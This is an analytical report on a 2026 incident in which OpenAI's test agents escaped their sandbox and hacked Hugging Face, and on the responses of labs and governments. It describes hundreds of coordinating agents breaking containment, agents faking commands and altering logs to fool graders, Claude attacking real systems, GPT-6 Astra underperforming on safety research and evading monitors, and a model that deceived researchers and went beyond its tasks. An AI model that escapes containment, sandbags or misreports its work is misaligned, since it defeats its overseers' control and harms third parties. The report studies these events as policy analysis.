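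Some security specialists see nothing new in the breach. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI made a classic design mistake by isolating the agents from one another but giving them all access to one shared service with an outside connection. Engineers have known for decades that sandboxes eventually fail, so they add further barriers and watch for a breakout. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the security specialist Jake Williams, who says that once staff knew which service the agents were attacking, the lack of extra monitoring was "nothing short of negligence".

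OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. That is a weak defence, because the company was testing whether its models could find unknown flaws, and had warned in 2025 that a model able to do so might escape a sandbox. Still, the failure wasn't entirely ordinary, because a responder who assumed that each agent was working alone would have had little reason to expect anything on this scale. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, found about 1,200 agents communicating in the period they studied, some 700 of which took part in the attack.

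The remaining explanation is pressure to keep testing. OpenAI has said that its later restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity" and that its pause in training caused serious delays, so its staff had reasons to avoid a long halt. But no published source shows anyone mentioning a deadline or a rival on 27 June or 7 July. Vaughan would answer that nobody needs to mention them in a culture of production. She may be right, but that could be said of any case where evidence of pressure is missing, so it isn't evidence of pressure here. Pressure also explains little about the omissions that would have taken the least effort to avoid, such as not reporting the May observations or not monitoring the tests with software that OpenAI already had.

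The facts published so far therefore suggest misjudgement and poor organisation more than a decision to accept a known risk. OpenAI understood in general that a model might escape, but its staff did not recognise the escape when it began, and the company had not arranged for anyone to put the warning signs together.

### Hindsight and missing records

The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI has not disclosed how many other alarms its responders handled that summer. If there were a hundred like the one on 27 June and only one led to a breach, stopping every time would have meant interrupting a hundred tests. That might have been worth it, but the choice would not have been obvious. Staff had less of an excuse on 5 July, when they knew for certain that the agents had taken over an internal system.

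Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI, which has its reputation and legal position to protect. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the week it published its findings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents, which could show whether the models had clear limits.

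The outside review does not fill the gap. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of that review, shows that three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, after the decisions of May, 27 June and 5 July, and studied how the agents behaved rather than how managers did.

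The agents' own records should also be read with some caution. Cotra found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents pretended to run one command while running another, apparently to fool the automated marker. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, but Cotra writes that agents altered some of the logs the investigators used.

One company's failures over one summer also cannot show how labs in general treat warnings. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models hacked real systems during testing, so weak containment was not unique to OpenAI. Finding out whether those companies had missed similar warnings beforehand would require internal messages and on-call notes from all three. The most useful OpenAI record would be whatever the on-call staff wrote on 27 June, when they had the facts and decided that the test could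 continue.

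## What the labs changed after the breach

Within weeks of disclosing the breach on 21 July 2026, OpenAI replaced the rules its staff had followed on 27 June. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their own models had broken into real companies' systems. The period from July to early December is therefore the best available before-and-after test of part (d), the claim that only an incident will change people's behaviour. The test is imperfect because AI models also became much better at hacking during those months, which alone might have led a lab to tighten its rules.

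### Pauses at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let each job restart once staff had checked it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards for completing tasks.

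OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, 38 days after the disclosure, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI has not published the cost of these delays. Experts quoted by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, put the computing cost of investigating the hack at $4 million to $15 million. That is very little for a company reportedly preparing a trillion-dollar stock-market listing, but the lost weeks of research may have cost far more.

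The new monitoring should last longer than the pauses. Software now inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

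The rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop. It would clearly have helped on 19 July, when staff took hours to begin stopping the tests, but on 27 June they might still have decided that hacking in a hacking test was a false alarm. OpenAI has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI says people still have to order it and fully automatic shutdown is a goal for later.

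### How OpenAI treated its first Critical model

Before the breach, OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. It first had to act on that promise on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

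OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and, in the same post, declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had made broadly available.

OpenAI kept its promise only loosely. It paused a lot of work on Astra, but some training and testing continued under the stricter security rules. OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were adequate, and it released Astra 27 days after the first announcement. Customers got only limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, which went first to a small group of testers.

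OpenAI did have evidence that Astra behaved better. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that led to the breach, and added decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement in the behaviour that caused the breach, although OpenAI, which sells the model, ran the tests itself.

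Later tests were less reassuring. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on making AI more capable.

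OpenAI slowed down again in late September. On the 25th it disclosed that its agents had used the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau in unexpected ways, though it found no sign of a break-in. The next day it announced that it was pausing training of its most advanced models, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). On the 28th it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

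The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had been due in October, and in tests it had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. The cancellation is the best evidence that OpenAI had become more cautious, because it held back a specific, more capable product within weeks of its planned launch. However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers may have waited only about a month longer for an improved model.

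### What the other labs disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure led other labs to check their own tests, though not all of them did so promptly or in public.

| Lab | Date of disclosure | When the hacking happened | What led to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | 11–13 July | Its own investigation, after Hugging Face had announced an attack |
| Anthropic | 30 July | From April | An internal review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
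| Meta | 5 August | Not stated | Not stated; the same contractor had run the tests that Anthropic reported |
| Google | 18 September | May | An inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal* |

Anthropic responded fastest. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, it stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching 141,006 test runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had identified three incidents. In each one, Claude was looking for a hidden piece of data and had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had left the internet connected because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic.

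In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the hacking and might never have learned of it without the review.

Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Meta blamed its incident on a testing company's misconfiguration. Ortutay names the company as Irregular, which said Anthropic had disclosed the underlying problem a week earlier. Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it found in a public repository.

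Google therefore had good reason to check its own tests once Anthropic named Irregular on 30 July and urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. Google confirmed the hacks 50 days later, and only after a journalist asked. It may not have looked, or it may have found the hacks and told only the companies affected. Either way, Anthropic's warning was not enough to make Google inform the public.

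Anthropic's first review also missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August, while collecting records for outside scrutiny by METR, in a set of runs that its search had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reasoning towards the conclusion that let it finish its task, and admits it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

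### What Anthropic had already started

Anthropic also paused some of its work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by publication. Software now blocks attempts to escape a test before the model can carry them out, and outside testers must verify that the internet is disconnected before each test.

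But the company's most disruptive changes came before the breach. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month, after flawed tasks began accumulating faster than staff could fix them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as being impossible or easy to cheat on. That month it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

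Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers changes made after the incidents but also describes the reassigned engineers, so a reader could easily think the breach prompted a decision that Anthropic had made three months earlier. The earlier work counts against the word "only" in part (d), because no public disaster prompted it. It also shows the limits of acting without a disaster, since Anthropic admits that its spring effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, which is where the incidents took place.

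The public details of OpenAI's breach also helped Anthropic's research. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other companies' simulated systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The difference supports both labs' view that cheating during training contributes to such incidents. Anthropic could not have tested this in the same way if OpenAI had kept the details secret.

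OpenAI published those details under pressure. Three days after the disclosure, as executives at other companies demanded more information, it told Fortune that it would publish a technical report. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, says that the 26 August report contains almost none of the models' own words and that OpenAI is wrong to think the problem is "mostly prosaic".

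### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours.

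The letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, requests American support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Despite its reputation, it does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Their main concern was AI that designs its own successors, which has little to do with how a model escaped from a test.

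The July letter's demand also predated the breach, though the breach may have persuaded more people to sign. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported.

Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the leading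 companies that would protect them from competitors.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on 30 November. They want labs to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

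Anthropic published its own perplexity figures four days later and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, because both companies have traced their incidents partly to cheating that models learned in such training.

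### Outside evaluators

The labs were faster to give outsiders access. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its incidents, compared with six days for the outside review at OpenAI. It also gave METR access to confidential records and staff.

Both labs then made permanent arrangements for outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow cuts to their reports but cannot stop publication. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company on an agreed subject. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and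 ask for delays.

This could help with the problem OpenAI had in June, when different teams held different parts of the evidence. An evaluator with wide access might combine them, and would have less reason than a manager to play down what they showed. But bank examiners have government authority, whereas METR and the others depend on the consent of the companies they examine. METR also now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mistake or a conflict of interest at one small non-profit would affect oversight of two leading labs.

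### What the responses cost

The table separates responses by how much the labs gave up. Costly actions used up research time or delayed a product. Reversible actions changed how a lab works, but the lab could easily undo them later.

| Type | Response | Date in 2026 | What it involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly action | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | July–August | Two weeks of training on models it planned to release |
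| Costly action | OpenAI held back its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Up to about five weeks' delay after the disclosure |
| Costly action | Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning | Before 31 August | Several weeks; some tasks stayed on hold |
| Costly action | OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | A product due in October |
| Reversible action | OpenAI widened monitoring and adopted the 30-minute rule | August | About 20% of the computing power used by monitored work |
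| Reversible action | OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework | August | New rules that it can revise again |
| Reversible action | Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work inside | October and November | Less control over what outsiders learn and publish |
| Words | "Pacing the Frontier" | 28 July | A request to the American government |
| Words | Amodei's call and plan | September and November | Limits that depend on a new law |
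| Words | Altman and Brockman's limits | 30 November | Limits that depend on other labs agreeing |

The actions that required a sacrifice from the labs were all temporary, and the longest training pause lasted weeks. None of the proposals that would slow AI development for longer has been carried out yet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded one of the groups behind the letter, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions each lab makes as it goes along.

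Public statements can still be useful if others can later hold the speakers to them. In September the same companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. A lab that has publicly asked for limits will find it harder to lobby against a law that imposes them.

### What carried on

The labs kept releasing new models at about the rate customers had come to expect. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the same week OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September.

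Recent incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause a catastrophe, but it still released Claude Fable 5.1. In the model's safety document, the company rates this risk as "low rather than very low". Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November.

OpenAI also gave its agents more to do outside the company. On 29 September, a day after it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a section to Astra's safety document about "dots", personal agents that run all the time and use GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and buy things through a customer's accounts. From 2 December, OpenAI offered them to subscribers paying $20 a month. The company argues that safeguards on its products would have prevented the July breach. Selling agents is consistent with that argument, but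 it gives many more people an agent that can act unsupervised.

Spending on computing continued to rise. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of up to about $740 billion for 2026, compared with about $410 billion the year before, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). This is weak evidence of how the labs responded to the breach, because companies sign data centre contracts years ahead and could hardly have cancelled them by October. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent much of their computing power from other companies, which make their own investment decisions.

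Training also continued during the pauses. Both labs mainly stopped certain kinds of reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. Forlini reports that OpenAI's other research and its work on customer products continued. METR calculated from OpenAI's records that the company's models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). The figure also covers months before the breach, so it cannot show whether progress slowed briefly in August.

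### Which changes the breach caused

The breach most clearly led Anthropic to search its test records, since Anthropic says so and the search began two days after OpenAI's announcement. It very probably led OpenAI to monitor all tests in which its stronger models use tools, because the lack of such monitoring was a failure the breach exposed. It very probably also led to the clearer rules on escalating alarms, which address another such failure.

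OpenAI has given different reasons for the rest. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Altman told *Time* that the decision to slow down was not about a single incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Eight days later, the company presented much the same safeguards as a response to the breach and, separately, to Astra's abilities. The two causes are hard to separate. The old framework would have required OpenAI to slow Astra's development even without a breach, and OpenAI had always expected to revise the framework before a model became Critical. But OpenAI might have been slower to conclude that Astra was dangerous if it had not just lost control of its agents.

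It is also unclear whether the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra shows a change in OpenAI's behaviour. The immediate reason was how the model behaved in testing, and labs had delayed models before. However, OpenAI decided on the delay days after admitting to further incidents, when another escape would have been especially embarrassing.

Altman's remark that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" supports part (d). Researchers had predicted such an event for years, as Astral Codex Ten and Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) both pointed out, so it apparently took an actual incident for Altman to feel a danger he had already read about. OpenAI's conduct fits the same pattern, since it issued a warning in 2025 but did not monitor the July tests.

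Anthropic's record fits part (d) less well, because the company had already frozen and rebuilt much of its training in April after seeing smaller signs of trouble. It also had a commercial reason to fix that problem, since a model that cheats in training is less useful to customers.

The labs' behaviour in these months also helps to separate misjudgement from incentives. OpenAI paused for two weeks without any promise from its competitors, so competition had not made a short pause impossible. Evidence of danger quickly changed how both companies contain and monitor their models, as one would expect if they had misjudged those risks. As the models of competition predict, the evidence had much less effect on how often they release new AI models, and their leaders now say that a longer slowdown would require action by governments or other labs.

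Neither company could have paused in response to the other's restraint. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was still saying it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Anthropic revealed its partial pause at the end of the month, after most of the work had resumed.

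## What governments changed after the breach, and the dispute over what it meant

People who agreed on the facts of the July breach disagreed about what kind of event it was, and each interpretation calls for a different remedy. If OpenAI staged the attack, regulators should punish deception. If it was an ordinary security lapse, they should inspect how labs run their tests. If it showed that labs can't reliably control their best models, governments may need the power to stop labs from building or releasing some of them.

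### Was it a marketing stunt?

Within days, some people suspected that the story was marketing. On 23 July Willison (2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in its title whether this was the first known runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". Platformer quotes a Bluesky user who called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models". OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a model that can break into a well-known company might impress investors.

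The order of events is the best evidence that the breach was not staged. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible, so OpenAI did not control how the news first came out. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a company would not invent an incident that made it pause training. He promised to "eat crow" if the pause turned out to be a planned rearrangement of hardware. Nothing published since suggests that it was.

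In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University in New York, argues that OpenAI's apology for the breach "doubles as an advertisement", though she denies that OpenAI planned the breach. She points out that OpenAI blamed how capable its models were rather than its own negligence. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its own power.

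Hugging Face also had an interest in the story, because it earns more when people use models that anyone can download. Alexander points out that the company's account gave one such model a flattering role. Both companies' descriptions therefore warrant some skepticism. But Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, doubts that any advertising benefit was worth admitting that OpenAI had lost control of its product.

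### An ordinary failure with ordinary remedies

Klonick thinks the models escaped because OpenAI switched off its safeguards and built its containment badly, and no outside body was checking. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Alderson says Hugging Face was an unusually easy target because its business involves running models and code that strangers upload.

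She worries that awe at the models will produce the wrong laws. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would cover companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue whose models cost at least $100 million in computing to train. These companies would have to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

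A kill switch helps an operator who knows that something is wrong and can't stop it. In July, OpenAI could stop its agents but took days to notice what they were doing. Klonick would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for tests inside labs, and liability for harm to third parties. A lawmaker could support all of these without believing that models are about to go rogue. Klonick also warns that bad rules are hard to remove, citing website cookie notices, which survive although they achieve little.

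This is only partly fair to the bill, which would also make companies report safety incidents, one of the things Klonick wants. Her account also explains OpenAI's decisions better than it explains the agents' behaviour. She wrote it four weeks before OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, and before outside investigators found that some 700 agents took part in the attack. After those findings, Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* suggested listening to the labs' calls for a slowdown. Carelessness alone does not explain why hundreds of agents acted together. The breach is evidence both that OpenAI was careless and that its models are hard to control.

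### Should a mild case reduce worry?

In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the breach was a reason to worry more because it came sooner and was more dramatic than he expected. He also saw two reasons to worry less. An inferior Chinese cyber-defence seemed to have worked, and as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed. Cowen called the net effect "indeterminate" and complained that few people were paying attention to the reassuring points.

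The point about Chinese defence rests on a misunderstanding of the timing. According to Alexander, the agents had already taken everything they were looking for before Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse the records of the attack. CEPA, a think tank, made the same mistake when it wrote that a Chinese model had "succeeded in defusing the danger". It concluded that policymakers should not rush into new laws. But CEPA was right that Hugging Face had first tried leading American models, whose safeguards blocked the work because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one.

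Alexander replies to Cowen's point about harm by arguing that the first case of a danger is often mild, as when the first sign of cancer is a slight cough. He thinks the breach settled whether AI would hack people without being told to, and that everyone already knew how much damage hacking can do.

A harmless outcome should lower estimates of how much damage an average escape does, but the total expected harm can still rise. If the breach convinces someone that such escapes are five times as likely as they had thought, but half as damaging on average, their estimate of the total expected harm rises two and a half times. Even halving the damage estimate would be generous in this case, because the agents were looking for the answers to a test, and the next group might look for something more valuable. The breach also did some damage. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity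 failures* (2026) reports that the agents got into five customer datasets.

### Was it evidence of misalignment?

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Fortune that no human was involved in the attack, nobody intended it, and it caused real harm. OpenAI itself had called the models' actions misaligned. Some of Platformer's critics answered that software has no intentions, so the only intent came from the prompt. This disagreement is mostly about words, since the test's instructions told the agents to solve each task by the intended method and they did something else.

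David Spies makes a better objection, which Alexander summarises. ExploitGym fails an agent that breaks in by a route the designers didn't intend, but some tasks have several routes and the agent isn't told which one counts. An agent that sees two routes must guess which is intended or steal the answer. If labs train models on similarly flawed tasks, the models learn that honest work often fails and cheating is rewarded. That would explain how the agents became misaligned, but it doesn't show that they were aligned.

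Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned people worried about misalignment not to claim too much. He suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training, in which case the breach could not show that such training fails. His caution is reasonable for the research prototype that led the attack, but less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI had made widely available on 9 July and had presumably trained to behave well. In OpenAI's later tests, Sol still targeted decoy systems more than half the time when its usual safeguards were off.

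The breach is therefore good evidence that labs can't rely on capable agents to respect limits by themselves, but weaker evidence about products that run with every safeguard on. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, used the breach to renew calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI. The case for a ban needs further arguments about systems much more powerful than those involved in the breach.

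### Rules that existed before the breach

Several of the strictest rules on frontier labs were not a response to July's events, though some took effect afterwards. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the California and New York laws, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026) describes the EU's powers.

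| Law | In force | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
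| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois is easy to misread, because its governor signed the law in the same month as the breach. Legislators had already passed it.

The federal government had also started to intervene. Fortune reports that in early June President Trump issued an order inviting labs to give officials 30 days' access to new models before release, but expressly ruling out compulsory licensing. Later that week the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff, until the government lifted the controls two weeks later.

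No published federal response to the Hugging Face breach was as forceful as the earlier restrictions on Anthropic's models. Officials imposed those restrictions because the models might be misused, without waiting for an attack. This counts against the claim that governments act only after a serious incident.

Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Fortune that most existing rules are "fundamentally limited" because they don't cover models that a lab uses internally. The July agents escaped during internal use.

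### Government action after the breach

| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general demand answers from OpenAI | None yet, but lawsuits could follow |
| Late August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | OpenAI must comply or object in court |
| 23 September | 26 attorneys general urge Congress to regulate | None |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
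| 30 September | California subpoenas OpenAI | OpenAI must comply or object in court |
| By mid-October | The European Commission reportedly questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Could lead to fines |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Court orders and penalties if the state wins |
| 30 November | Britain proposes an international compact | Undecided |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines under the accord | Voluntary |
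| Early December | Members of Congress put forward stronger bills | None unless passed |

State attorneys general acted first. They could already investigate companies that endanger or mislead the public without a new law. In August, attorneys general from 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). All 15 were Republicans, and they told OpenAI to preserve its evidence (Mack, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, 2026). They argued that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

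New York's Democratic attorney general, Letitia James, led the September appeal to Congress. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) describes a coalition of 26 that included a Republican and argued that the industry could not police itself. Concern about the breach was therefore not confined to one party, although most of the officials acted with members of their own party.

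**California** took the most serious legal step by suing OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and deceiving the public about safety. Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that interferes with rights a community shares. He wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

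According to Xinhua, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested those figures. If they are right, officials learned of about two-thirds of the incidents only because a state had the power to ask about them.

The fines would be small unless the court counts violations broadly. The state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation for each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer as a violation. Even so, an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

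Public Citizen and other non-profits have also sued to block further development of the most advanced models, relying partly on warnings from the AI companies' own leaders (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026).

### The White House accord

President Trump and the companies called their accord of 29 September "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The signatories promised safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)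 reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed rapid construction of data centres.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the dates listed in The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a date faces embarrassment but no penalty.

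The summer's incidents clearly influenced the accord's content. Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) quotes a commitment to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face. The idea of self-regulation predates OpenAI's disclosure of the breach. Fortune cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering an industry standards body the week before.

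### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress were already working on AI legislation when OpenAI disclosed the breach. In June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, which was too soon for the breach to have inspired the bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main provisions as independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

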